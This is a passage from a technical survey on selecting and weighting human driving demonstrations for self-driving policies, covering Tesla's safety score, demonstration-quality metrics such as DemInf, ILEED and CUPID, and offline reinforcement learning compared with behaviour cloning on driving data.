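The best argument for using a score is that it can detect skill that a short clip doesn't show. Drivers who leave plenty of room and look far ahead rarely need to brake hard. Any one of their clips may look ordinary, but a month without hard braking is evidence that they drive well.

The score is weaker evidence about behaviour it leaves out. None of Tesla's inputs covers stop signs, red lights or turn signals. InsideEVs' *Tesla Safety Score needs work* reports that a driver testing an early version could speed, ignore red lights and leave his turn signal off without losing points. Tesla has since added speeding, but under the definition in version 2.2, someone driving at 60 mph on an empty street with a 25 mph limit still loses nothing. The score also doesn't penalise driving too slowly, so a driver who holds up a queue at every merge can score 100.

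Filtering by driver also can't correct a habit that safe and unsafe drivers share. If both groups roll through stop signs equally often, removing the unsafe drivers from the training data won't make the policy do it less.

Even when the groups differ, the effect of filtering drivers can be small. Suppose the worst 10% of drivers squeeze into small gaps at 40% of merges, and everyone else does so at 20%. A policy trained to imitate all the drivers does so at 22% of merges. Suppose a safety score then catches half of the worst drivers but wrongly removes a sixth of the others. This discards a fifth of all drivers, yet a policy trained on the rest still squeezes into small gaps at 21.25% of merges. Filtering individual merges instead of drivers would work much better.

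Hard braking can also be the right response. The UN's model of a competent driver brakes at more than twice Tesla's hard-braking threshold. Other people's mistakes are a common reason to brake. In the 100-Car Study, the driver of the instrumented car was not at fault in about 10% of the 9,125 recorded crashes, near-crashes and less serious incidents.

Telematics scores are more useful for choosing drivers than for choosing days or clips, because one necessary hard stop can sharply lower a daily score but barely change a monthly one. Suppose a driver slows at more than 0.1 g for 60 seconds in a day, and brakes hard for two of those seconds because a child runs into the road. The hard-braking input is then 3.3%, which lowers the day's score from 100 to 78. If the driver covers the same distance every day and scores 100 on the other 29, the monthly score is still 99.3. A filter that uses monthly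 scores would keep this driver, but one that uses daily scores would probably discard the day, including a good example of emergency braking.

### Drivers who know their score

When Tesla introduced the score in 2021, drivers had a strong reason to raise it. Tesla used a seven-day average of the score to decide who could join the test programme for its Full Self-Driving software, according to Tesla North's *How Tesla’s Safety Score (Beta) is Calculated* (2021).

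In CleanTechnica's *I'd Bet Tesla's "Safety Score" Has Increased Safe Driving Significantly* (2021), a Tesla owner says he drove "super cautiously" but still lost points for braking hard to stop at a yellow light and crosswalk. He also worried that driving "too much like a grandpa" around other cars would be neither safe nor respectful. He could have protected his score by going through the yellow light. Tesla later stopped counting hard braking when the car detects a yellow light, but only on cars with a newer computer, and the cameras sometimes miss the light.

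The formula leaves other ways to raise a score without driving better:

- **Braking gently more often.** Hard braking is a share of all braking, so another minute of needless gentle braking would raise the score on the day with the child from 78 to 91.
- **Letting the car drive the difficult parts.** Most of the inputs ignore driving with Autosteer or FSD, as well as the five seconds after the driver takes over.
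- **Using FSD a lot.** The main screen of Tesla's app shows a combined score that counts every FSD mile as 100. Someone who scores 70 but uses FSD for 80% of their miles gets a combined score of 94.

A developer can avoid the last problem by using only the score for manual driving. The others are harder to detect. If enough owners brake needlessly to improve their scores, a filter will favour their clips, and the policy will learn to do the same.

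Drivers' responses to a score are harmful only when they improve the score without improving the driving. An owner who leaves a bigger gap just to get a better score still provides a good demonstration, because the policy copies the gap but not the motive. A developer could prevent harmful responses by using a score that drivers don't know about, but would then be grading customers without telling them.

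### Whether any developer selects data this way

No developer seems to have said publicly that it uses a telematics score to select training data. Tesla says its score is meant to give drivers feedback, encourage safer driving and potentially reduce insurance costs.

Tesla also used safety scores to decide which customers could join its test programme. Business Insider's *Tesla's new software update can grade your driving skills* reports that drivers with a favourable score for one week could request access to the software. Tesla was choosing people to supervise its software rather than drivers for it to imitate. The choice may have affected training data indirectly if Tesla later trained on moments when these drivers took over, but it would still not have filtered ordinary human driving.

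Li Auto came closest to filtering drivers by telematics safety score. It rejected owners for behaviour that these scores also measure, but it did not describe a formula for predicting crashes.

Tesla could easily combine its safety scores with its driving clips. It promises not to link driving data to a customer's account by default, but that might not prevent this, because the car could attach its score to each clip without the owner's name.

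## Estimating the quality of demonstrations from the data alone

Safety scores, human raters and legal models all apply a standard from outside the log. Some methods are meant to work without one, estimating quality from the recorded situations and actions, and sometimes from who recorded them. Such methods would suit a fleet log, which is far too large to grade by hand. Nearly all the evidence below comes from robot arms, simulated walking robots and games. The closest test on driving is the earlier PAD experiment, whose demonstrations came from planning software rather than people.

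### Smooth and typical demonstrations

The simplest scores measure smoothness. One is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Another is spectral arc length, which splits a movement's speed profile into slow and fast oscillations, plots the strength of each, and measures the length of the resulting curve. Shaky movements have longer curves. The developer ranks the demonstrations by score and drops the worst. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) does this for robots with its own score and drops a fixed fraction, so somebody still has to decide how much of the data is bad.

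Smoothness filtering assumes that unskilled people move less smoothly, which is plausible when they are operating a robot arm by remote control. *Learning from the Best* (Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, 2026) reports 16% higher success with a sixth of the data on RoboMimic, a benchmark of robot-arm demonstrations by human operators. On a real robot, a related score gave a 20% improvement with half the data. The assumption is weaker for driving, because a driver who is looking at a phone and doesn't brake for a pedestrian drives more smoothly than one who brakes.

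Outlier scores rely instead on bad demonstrations being unusual. An *isolation forest* describes each demonstration with a few numbers and splits the data at random values of these numbers until every demonstration is on its own. Unusual demonstrations take fewer splits to separate. A *nearest-neighbour* score measures how far a demonstration is from those most similar to it.

### An audit of seven metrics

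*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) tested whether such scores find the demonstrations that harm a policy. In a simple simulator, a robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal. A scripted controller with access to the exact state of the simulation supplied good demonstrations. Bedi then introduced defects into 40% of them and ran the metrics without labels showing which ones were defective.

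Bedi tested two kinds of defect separately. The subtle kind included shaky noise, a tremor, a detour, and cutting the recording to about half its length. In the other kind, the gripper opened while the arm was carrying the object, so the robot dropped it. This is a wrong action at a key moment, but the rest of the movement can look normal.

Five of the metrics use only the actions or the length of the recording: smoothness (spectral arc length), entropy (how much the actions vary, with more variation counting as better), length, an isolation forest, and an ensemble that combines several features. The other two, a nearest-neighbour score and trajectory alignment, also use the path the robot took. Trajectory alignment measures how well a path agrees with the dataset as a whole.

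In the table, detection is each metric's AUC for ranking good demonstrations above defective ones, where 0.5 again means guessing. To measure success for each metric, Bedi trained a policy on 150 of the demonstrations the metric kept and let it attempt the task 50 times. The figures are averages over three random seeds, and a dash means there is no figure.

| Data selected by | Detection: subtle | Success: subtle | Detection: wrong action | Success: wrong action |
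|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect curation | – | 72.0% | – | 62.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.871 | – | 0.863 | 48.0% |
| Length | 0.625 | 56.7% | 0.500 | 38.7% |
| Trajectory alignment | 0.528 | – | 0.762 | 37.3% |
| No curation | – | 55.3% | – | 36.0% |
| Isolation forest | 0.968 | 71.3% | 0.543 | 35.3% |
| Ensemble | 0.002 | 56.0% | 0.291 | 32.0% |
| Entropy | 0.000 | 41.3% | 0.469 | 30.7% |
| Smoothness | 0.478 | 70.0% | 0.244 | 27.3% |

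The isolation forest was excellent at finding subtle defects but almost useless for finding wrong actions. Ranking by smoothness usually put the demonstrations in which the robot dropped the object above the good ones. Ranking by entropy put almost every subtly defective demonstration above every good one, because noise and tremor make the actions vary more.

For wrong actions, only the nearest-neighbour score clearly improved the policy. It recovered 12 of the 26.7 percentage points between no curation and perfect curation (about 45%, although Bedi describes it as a third). Smoothness, entropy and the ensemble did worse than no curation, but the differences were within the variation between seeds. The audit is therefore decent evidence that these three metrics don't help with wrong actions, but only weak evidence that they make the policy worse.

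The success rates for subtle defects are even less reliable, since they varied between seeds by up to 20 points for some metrics. The policy trained on data curated by smoothness succeeded 70.0% of the time, although smoothness detected these defects no better than chance. The ensemble ranked nearly all the defective demonstrations first, but the policy trained on its selection did only as well as one trained without curation.

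Bedi concludes that detecting defects doesn't guarantee a better policy, because trajectory alignment detected wrong actions about as well as the nearest-neighbour score but barely improved success. The conclusion is probably true in general, but trajectory alignment was noticeably worse at detection (0.762 versus 0.863), which may explain part of the difference in success.

The audit also covers only one task, one type of policy and artificial defects. Bedi chose the defects so that one kind would show up in the actions and the other only in the path, which means the action-only metrics failed partly by design. Human operators' mistakes may be easier to detect, which could explain why Kulkarni and colleagues found that smoothness filtering helped. But driving has plenty of mistakes like the dropped object. For example, a driver can pull out very smoothly into a gap that is much too small.

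### Predictable actions

DemInf, a method that Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, developed for robots, prefers demonstrations with predictable actions. It uses the mutual information between situations $S$ and actions $A$:

$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S)$$

$H(A)$ measures how varied the actions are across the whole dataset, and $H(A \mid S)$ measures how uncertain the action remains once the situation is known. The value is high if demonstrators vary their actions between situations but act consistently within each one. Without $H(A)$, demonstrations in which the robot never moved would get a perfect score.

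DemInf works in four steps:

1. Neural networks compress each situation and each short sequence of actions into a few numbers.
2. For every recorded moment, the method estimates from the distances to similar moments how much it contributes to the mutual information. The contribution is roughly $\ln\big(p(a \mid s)/p(a)\big)$, which is positive if the action is more common in this situation than in general.
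3. It averages the contributions over each demonstration.
4. The developer drops the demonstrations with the lowest averages.

Hejna and colleagues score whole demonstrations because the crucial moments can be the hardest to predict. In one of their tasks, the contribution was lowest while the robot grasped the object, so a filter on single moments could remove the grasp and keep the easy movement towards it. In driving, such a filter might likewise remove a merge and keep the approach to it.

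On one RoboMimic task, filtering with DemInf improved the policy by over 10% compared with training on all the demonstrations. But when a real robot had to put a pen in a cup, training on all of them worked slightly better than training on the half that DemInf ranked highest.

DemInf should also help find clips in which the driver reacts to something the car's sensors can't detect, like the earlier driver who could see over a hedge. These clips are otherwise hard to find, but DemInf should give them low scores because the driver's actions look unpredictable from the recorded situation.

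The method assumes that every demonstration completes the task, and it can rate long pauses highly because they are predictable. Hejna and colleagues recommend removing pauses before applying it. That is harder in a fleet log, where some pauses are needless and others are stops for pedestrians.

### Skilled demonstrators

ILEED, which Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, introduced, also uses the identity of whoever recorded each demonstration. When there is a fixed list of possible actions, it assumes that demonstrator $i$ follows the best policy $\pi^*$ with probability $\rho_i$ and otherwise picks an action at random:

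$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions and $\rho_i(s)$ is the demonstrator's skill in situation $s$. Training fits the policy and the skill levels together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Because skill can depend on the situation, ILEED can in principle learn merging from one driver and parking from another.

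Good demonstrators can be identified from the data even when they are a minority. In a simple game with obstacles, Beliaev and colleagues used one competent demonstrator and nine who acted almost at random. ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.18 for behaviour cloning. The nine bad demonstrators didn't agree with each other, so the competent one's behaviour was the only consistent pattern in the data.

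ILEED's gain was smaller on human demonstrations. On seven selections of RoboMimic data, it succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for a strong version of behaviour cloning. With all the demonstrations combined, both methods reached 78.0%.

The main problem for driving is that drivers' mistakes aren't random. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, list this as a weakness of ILEED and propose a method that allows for systematic mistakes. Their method trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each action, and uses the differences between demonstrators to split the data into good and bad behaviour. In simulated locomotion tasks, a policy trained this way beat every other method that learned from the mixed data.

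But the data don't show which kind is good, so the scores can be reversed. An expert therefore has to check at least one action, and if its label is wrong, the method swaps all the labels. The method also assumes that demonstrators differ only in how much good behaviour they show. Real drivers also differ in where they drive, so the method could separate city driving from highway driving instead of good driving from bad. Pan and colleagues mention recordings from electric cars as a motivation but didn't test their method on them.

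### Learning from a few labels

Other methods use more labels from the start. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019), a random 20% of the data comes with confidence scores, each the probability that an action is good. The method uses these scores to learn how much weight to give the rest of the data. This assumes that the scores are right and that the scored examples are similar to the others. In the experiments, a trained classifier provided the scores, so they didn't test how well people can do this.

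A method called WGAIL needs no labels. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) explains that it estimates the confidence scores while it trains the policy, using a network that learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations. But according to Pan and colleagues, WGAIL needs most of the demonstrations to be good, while the version with labels doesn't.

### Rankings made by adding noise

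D-REX, from Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, creates its own bad examples:

1. It trains a policy by behaviour cloning.
2. It makes this policy act at random some of the time, with several levels of randomness.
3. It ranks the resulting trajectories, treating those with less randomness as better.
4. It trains a reward function to agree with the ranking, using the same kind of pairwise model as for human ratings.
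5. It trains a new policy to maximise that reward.

D-REX relies on the assumption that the demonstrators do better than chance and that adding noise makes their behaviour worse. This usually holds, since a car with random steering soon leaves the road. Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, and it beat the best demonstration on all of them except Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14.

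In the game Q\*bert, D-REX exploited a known loophole to score 22,544 points, while the best demonstration scored 850. A reward function learned this way can therefore lead to behaviour that no demonstrator showed. Such behaviour is harmless in a game, but a developer would have to check for it carefully in a car.

### When most drivers are wrong

Most of these methods treat behaviour as good if it is common or if demonstrators agree on it. This is a problem at stop signs, where rolling through can be more common than stopping. In the two north-eastern towns, roughly 85% of drivers rolled through and 15% stopped fully.

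Trajectory alignment compares each driver with the group, so the 15 drivers who stop get the worst scores. They also score worst on smoothness, because stopping and setting off again involves larger changes in speed than rolling. They do better on the nearest-neighbour score because they resemble each other. But if only 5 clips in 1,000 show a full stop, most of the ten nearest neighbours of each full stop are rolling stops, so the correct drivers are scored as outliers.

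ILEED concludes that the 15 drivers have no skill. If stopping and rolling are the only two actions, it can explain the data in two ways:

- The best policy is to roll. The 85 drivers are experts, and the 15 chose at random. The probability of the recorded actions is $0.5^{15}$.
- The best policy is to stop. The 15 drivers are experts, and the 85 chose at random. The probability is $0.5^{85}$.

The first explanation is $2^{70}$ times more likely under ILEED's model, so the policy learns to roll. If ILEED gives each driver a single skill level for all situations, the drivers who stop still get a high one, because they act like the other drivers most of the time. The result is then close to plain behaviour cloning, and the policy still rolls about 85% of the time.

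DemInf can also reject the full stops. Suppose half the clips show this stop sign and the other half show red lights, where every driver stops. Stopping then makes up 57.5% of all actions but only 15% of actions at the stop sign.

| Action | Share in that situation | Share overall | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll at the stop sign | 85% | 42.5% | 0.69 |
| Stop at the red light | 100% | 57.5% | 0.55 |
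| Stop at the stop sign | 15% | 57.5% | −1.34 |

A filter that drops the lowest scores therefore removes the legal stops at the stop sign first. If there were no red lights and nobody stopped anywhere else, full stops and rolling stops would contribute equally.

D-REX may even learn that stopping is bad. The cloned policy stops 15% of the time, but if noise replaces half of its decisions with a coin flip between stopping and rolling, the rate rises to 32.5%. Noisier drives therefore contain more stops, and D-REX ranks them as worse. Random pedal movements would rarely produce a neat full stop, so the effect might be smaller with realistic noise.

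Consensus still helps identify uncommon bad driving. If 5 of 100 drivers jump a queue, most of these methods would correctly rate them lower. But the log doesn't show whether the minority in a given situation are the reckless drivers or the only careful ones, so a developer has to know that already.

### Judging demonstrations by the policy's success

CUPID, which Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, developed for robot arms, doesn't depend on agreement. It estimates how each demonstration affects the trained policy's success:

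1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Let it attempt the task, for example 25 times on a real robot or 100 times in a simulator.
3. Mark each attempt as a success (+1) or a failure (−1).
4. Estimate how much each demonstration contributed to the actions in each attempt.
5. Drop the demonstrations that contributed most to failure and least to success.

The estimated influence of a demonstration $\xi$ is

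$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

where $\tau$ is an attempt by the policy, $R(\tau)$ its mark and $H$ its number of steps. $\Psi_a$ estimates how much the policy's log-probability of taking action $a'$ in situation $s'$ would change if the demonstrated action $a$ counted slightly more in training. The formula adds up these effects, with a plus sign for successful attempts and a minus sign for failed ones.

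Agia and colleagues ran an experiment in which most of the demonstrations used the less reliable strategy. A robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations involved sliding the bin, and the other third involved picking it up and repositioning it first. They then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding became unreliable. The policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and failed every time.

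DemInf gave the pick-up demonstrations lower scores because they were more varied, so the policy trained on its selection kept sliding the bin. The policy trained on data curated with CUPID picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84–88% of attempts. This was only one task, with 25 attempts per policy, but it shows the problem with consensus more directly than the stop-sign calculations do.

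CUPID also did well on RoboMimic, where the demonstrations differ in quality. DemInf kept the demonstrations labeled as highest quality in the benchmark, but policies trained on CUPID's selection did as well as those trained on DemInf's, or better. So the demonstrations that look good to people are not always the most useful. Curation isn't always worthwhile, since in one of the tasks removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

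Using CUPID for driving would require a good simulator, since the policy has to drive and sometimes fail. Computing the influence of every demonstration also takes about as much compute as training the policy, which is a lot for a fleet log. PAD shows that a similar calculation is possible for a driving planner, using a benchmark score instead of success and failure.

The larger problem is that the developer must first define success. Suppose a policy rolls through stop signs in a simulator and never crashes. If success means arriving without a crash, every attempt scores +1, and CUPID should favour the demonstrations that taught the policy to roll. Every attempt with an illegal roll scores −1 if the developer counts the roll as a failure, and CUPID should then favour the drivers who stopped. The developer's definition of success therefore determines which drivers the next policy imitates,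 even when the log and the current policy stay the same.

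## Weighting demonstrations by how they turned out

With CUPID, a developer judges a demonstration by how well the trained policy drives. The developer can also judge each recording by what happened to the human driver in it. This requires a *reward function*, which gives every recorded moment a number, such as a small positive number for each metre of progress and a large negative one for a crash. Offline reinforcement learning uses these numbers to find a policy that earns more reward than the human drivers did.

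The *return* is the sum of rewards from one moment onwards, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. $Q(s,a)$ is the average return after a driver takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V(s)$ is the average return across everything drivers do in that situation. The *advantage* is the difference, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$.

### Deriving the weights

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, start from two aims. The policy should choose actions with high advantages, and it should stay close to the recorded behaviour, since a log contains little information about actions that nobody took. In each situation, the policy should therefore maximise

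$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_h(a \mid s)}.$$

The first sum is the expected advantage. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human drivers, and $\beta$ is the price of departing from them. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot improve the total, so $A(s,a) - \beta \log\big(\pi(a \mid s)/\pi_h(a \mid s)\big)$ must be the same for every action. Solving for $\pi$ gives

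$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_h(a \mid s)\; e^{A(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)},$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the earlier formula for weighted behaviour cloning, with $w = e^{A/\beta}$.

In the merge example, 60% of drivers wait and 40% go. If waiting turns out 5 seconds better on average, once the reward function has converted danger into seconds, the advantages are +2 for waiting and −3 for going.

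| $\beta$ (seconds) | Weight of waiting | Weight of going | Policy waits | Average weight, $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 62% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 0.55 | 80% | 1.11 |
| 1 | 7.39 | 0.05 | 99.6% | 4.45 |

As in direct preference optimisation, the developer has to choose $\beta$, and a smaller value moves the policy further from its starting point. Peng and colleagues found that a fixed constant works well.

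The last column shows the effect on situations. Because advantages average zero in each situation, $Z$ is at least 1, and it is larger where the choice of action matters more. If the log is half merges and half open road where the driver's actions make no difference, merges make up 82% of the weighted data when $\beta$ is 1. These weights increase the share of difficult situations, which a quality filter usually shrinks. Dividing by $Z(s)$ would cancel this increase, but Peng and colleagues' training loss leaves out that division.

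Exponential weights can also grow very large. With $\beta$ at 1, an action with an advantage of 10 gets about 22,000 times the weight of an average one, so Peng and colleagues cap the weights.

### Filtering, conditioning and learned values

The simplest way to use outcomes is to keep only the recordings with the highest returns. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) calls this filtered behaviour cloning. Like a filter on hard brakes per mile, it favours motorway driving. If the reward is progress, 30 seconds on a motorway at 30 m/s gives a return of 900, while 30 seconds in a city at 8 m/s gives 240. Subtracting $V(s)$ from the return fixes this by comparing each driver with others in the same situation, and Peng and colleagues found this subtraction crucial in their experiments.

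A *return-conditioned* policy is trained on recordings labelled with their returns, and the developer requests a high return when the policy drives. Chen, Lu and colleagues built such a policy with the kind of network used for language models (*Decision Transformer*, 2021), and *RvS* (2021) describes a version that uses the average reward per step. The earlier Bayes' rule formula for labels also applies here, with the requested return as $c$ (*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

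A developer can use the advantage as the label instead. According to *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026), simple versions of this usually do worse than dedicated reinforcement learning, and the policy may ignore the label and go back to plain imitation. To fix this, the paper proposes sampling actions from the unlabelled policy and adding them to the training data with estimates of their advantages.

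*Implicit Q-learning*, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) introduced, learns the values before it weights anything. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) lists its three steps:

1. Fit $Q(s,a)$ to the immediate reward plus the value of the next situation, by squared error.
2. Fit $V(s)$ to the $Q$-values of the recorded actions, with an asymmetric squared error that counts $Q$-values above $V$ by $\tau$ and those below it by $1-\tau$.
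3. Train the policy by weighted behaviour cloning, with the exponential of the advantage as the weight.

With $\tau = 0.5$, the value of the merge is the human average, 0. With $\tau = 0.9$, it is 1.66, and as $\tau$ approaches 1, it approaches 2, the value of waiting. $V$ then describes a driver who picks the best of the actions people take. This lets the method combine the good start of one recording with the good end of another, which no filter on whole recordings can do.

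### The late amber light

These methods differ most when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose that running a late amber light saves 20 seconds and causes a crash once in 1,000 times. In 10,000 clips of drivers approaching such a light, 7,000 drivers stop and 3,000 run it, and three of those who run it crash. The return, in seconds, is 0 for a stop, 20 for a safe run, and $20 - C$ for a crash, where $C$ is the penalty for crashing.

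A filter that removes bad outcomes keeps 999 of every 1,000 clips in which somebody ran the light. The table shows how often each resulting policy runs the light. The weighted versions use $\beta = 20$ seconds.

| Method | Runs the light, $C$ = 10,000 s | Runs the light, $C$ = 100,000 s |
|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 30% | 30% |
| Drop the crashes | 30% | 30% |
| Keep the 30% of clips with the highest returns | 99.9% | 99.9% |
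| Condition on a return of 20 | 100% | 100% |
| Weight by each clip's own return | 54% | 54% |
| Weight by the average return of the action | 41% | 0.8% |

Only the last method depends on how bad a crash is. On average, running the light is worth $20 - C/1000$ seconds, where $C$ is the penalty for a crash in seconds. The method therefore makes the policy run the light less often than people do only if $C$ is more than 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. At 20 dollars an hour, that is 111 dollars, and almost anyone would put the cost of a crash higher. But the log doesn't contain $C$, so somebody has to set it.

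The return-conditioned policy fails because every driver who saved 20 seconds ran the light. Requesting a return of 0 instead would make the car always stop, but the developer would already have to know that stopping is better. Weighting each clip by its own return also fails, because a weight cannot go below zero. A crash can at most remove its own clip, and it doesn't lower the weights of the other 999. The simplest version of Peng and colleagues' method uses recorded returns this way, but they preferred to combine the returns with learned values, which makes the estimates less noisy.

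*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proves that a policy conditioned on an outcome can reliably achieve it only if the outcome doesn't depend on chance events outside the policy's control. In the paper's simplest example, one action always earns 1, while two gambles lose on average. One of the gambles still earns 1 half the time, so a policy conditioned on earning 1 takes that gamble in a third of cases, however large the dataset. In tests on this game, a return-conditioned policy scored −0.02, while conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns the value of each action, scored the maximum of 1.0.

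Their own remedy, ESPER, still conditions on return but changes how each recording is labeled. It sorts recordings into groups that don't depend on how the chance events turned out, and labels each recording with its group's average return. Everybody who ran the amber light would get the same label, including the three who crashed. ESPER also scored 1.0 in the gambling game. At Connect Four against an opponent that played partly at random, it scored 0.99 and CQL scored 0.61. Paster and colleagues list driving among the real tasks with this kind of randomness, and *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (2023) proposes a return-conditioned method designed for such driving.

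### What a value function needs to average over luck

The best reply to the luck problem is that learned values average out luck. Implicit Q-learning fits $Q$ by squared error, and the best fit to many different outcomes is their average. Its second step favours high values, but only when comparing actions, after $Q$ has averaged over luck.

This reply is correct, but it assumes that the log contains enough crashes. With 3,000 recorded runs and a true rate of one crash in 1,000, there is a 5% chance that the log has none. Running the light then looks like a gain of 20 seconds with no risk, whatever $C$ is. If a crash counts as a loss of 50,000 seconds, the method should reject the manoeuvre, but it will accept it whenever the log has fewer than two crashes, which happens 20% of the time. For a manoeuvre that causes a crash once in 100,000 times, the log would need 300,000 examples to be equally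 reliable. If a developer has already dropped the crashes as bad driving, the value function has no data from which to estimate the risk.

The network also has to recognise which clips are alike. If it learns to identify the three crashes by an irrelevant detail, such as a red van at the kerb, it gives them low values and the other runs high ones, so the values again reflect luck.

Conservative methods don't help here because the log doesn't contain the bad outcome. CQL lowers the values of actions that are missing from the data, but running this light is well represented, since 3,000 drivers did it.

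Developers therefore penalise signs of danger that are more common than crashes, such as a short time to collision, or add failures from simulation.

### When offline reinforcement learning should beat cloning

Kumar and colleagues asked when offline reinforcement learning is worth its extra difficulty. They compared mathematical guarantees for the two approaches and then tested them on mazes, simulated robots and Atari games. Their theory gives the advantage to offline reinforcement learning under three conditions:

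- **Few critical situations.** In most situations many actions are good enough, and only a few demand exactly the right one, such as steering through a narrow doorway. Rewards quickly reveal which actions are good enough, while a clone still tries to copy the expert precisely.
- **Noisy data with good coverage.** The recordings include mistakes, but they also cover the situations that an excellent policy would meet.
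- **Long tasks.** With noisy data of this kind, the bound on the error grows with the square root of the task's length, while the bound for cloning grows in proportion to it. Making the task four times as long doubles one bound and quadruples the other.

If the demonstrations come from a perfect expert and the task has no such structure, no method can do much better than cloning. Cloning is also competitive when every step is critical, as on a path along a cliff.

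The largest gains came from noisy data. On three robot tasks, CQL trained on a noisy expert's attempts, including failures, succeeded 86–92% of the time, while policies cloned from the same number of clean expert demonstrations succeeded 15–33% of the time. On clean human demonstrations, which are more like a fleet log, the two methods were much closer. Without careful tuning, CQL did worse than cloning on three tasks with a simulated robot hand, and neither method succeeded on a fourth. After tuning, CQL did better than cloning at hammering (78% against 71%), about as well at handling a pen, and worse at opening a door (79% against 86%).

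Driving clearly meets two of the conditions. Most of a drive is forgiving, but the choice matters at occasional moments such as a merge, and half an hour at ten decisions a second is 18,000 decisions. Driving only partly meets the condition on noisy data. Fleet logs contain plenty of mediocre driving but very few failures, and Kumar and colleagues' noisy data was so useful because it included failures. We should therefore expect a modest advantage from the logs alone and a larger one when developers add failures. Cloning remains the right baseline. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if a sophisticated method can't beat cloning, the data may not contain enough information for reliable improvement.

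### Waymo's combination of imitation and rewards

The first large experiment on real driving data wasn't purely offline. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, most of them at Waymo, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. Their policy practised in a simulator in which all other road users repeated their recorded movements. Its training objective added the imitation loss to a reward with only two terms:

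- a penalty that grows as the car gets closer than 1 m to another vehicle
- a penalty that grows as it gets closer than 1 m to the edge of the road, or leaves it

Imitation was meant to teach the policy everything else, including obeying traffic rules. A separate model identified difficult segments by predicting whether one of Waymo's planners would crash or nearly crash in them. The table compares policies trained on the most difficult tenth of segments. A failure is any collision or departure from the road, and progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver. Closed-loop imitation also trains the policy in the simulator, but only to resemble human driving.

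| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Rewards only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and rewards | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest segments, the combination failed 38% less often than the best imitation method. Across all segments it failed slightly more often, although the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. It covered 12% less distance than the human drivers, which is unsurprising because its reward penalises closeness and gives nothing for progress.

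Some of the combination's failures may not be real. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each of the two best methods. In 15 of the combination's failures, another vehicle hit the car because the car had departed from the recorded drive and the other vehicle couldn't react. This happened in only 6 of the closed-loop imitator's failures. The combination also caused 7 collisions by entering the wrong lane or merging badly, while the closed-loop imitator caused none.

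*CIMRL* (2024) used reinforcement learning to improve on the trajectories of a cloned model in the Waymax simulator. The resulting policy had far fewer collisions than the cloned model, but its rate of violations stayed high.

### Learning from the logs alone

Guillen-Perez (2025), in *From Imitation to Optimization*, compared CQL with cloning using about 200,000 scenes from Waymo's open dataset and the same network design. In 1,000 new scenes, CQL collided in 4.1% and succeeded in 54.4%, compared with 31.1% and 17.3% for the best clone.

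This result probably overstates the benefit of rewards, because the clones were weak. Grislain and colleagues' clone collided in 22% of scenes in the same simulator, and Lu and colleagues' clones did far better on Waymo's own data. Guillen-Perez also trained the clones by squared error, which can average two good actions into a bad one. CQL neither succeeded nor crashed in about 41% of scenes, so some of its safety may have come from not driving very far. The study is a single-author preprint, and nobody seems to have repeated it.

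*Beyond Policy Support* (2026), from the truck manufacturer TRATON and the Swedish university KTH, reports a stricter comparison. Selim, Cipriani and Johansson trained a clone, a plain offline reinforcement learner and an improved version of that learner with the same network and data. They tested all three on nuPlan, a benchmark built from real driving that scores severe failures, efficiency and comfort (*Sequence of Expert*, 2025). In the tests, other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car.

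Plain offline reinforcement learning beat the cloned policy in four of six tests and lost in two, mostly by small margins. It scored 70.1 against the cloned policy's 68.2 on the hard scenes with reactive traffic, but 90.7 against 92.0 on the random scenes with replayed traffic. These results fit the expectation that reinforcement learning gains only a modest advantage from logs alone.

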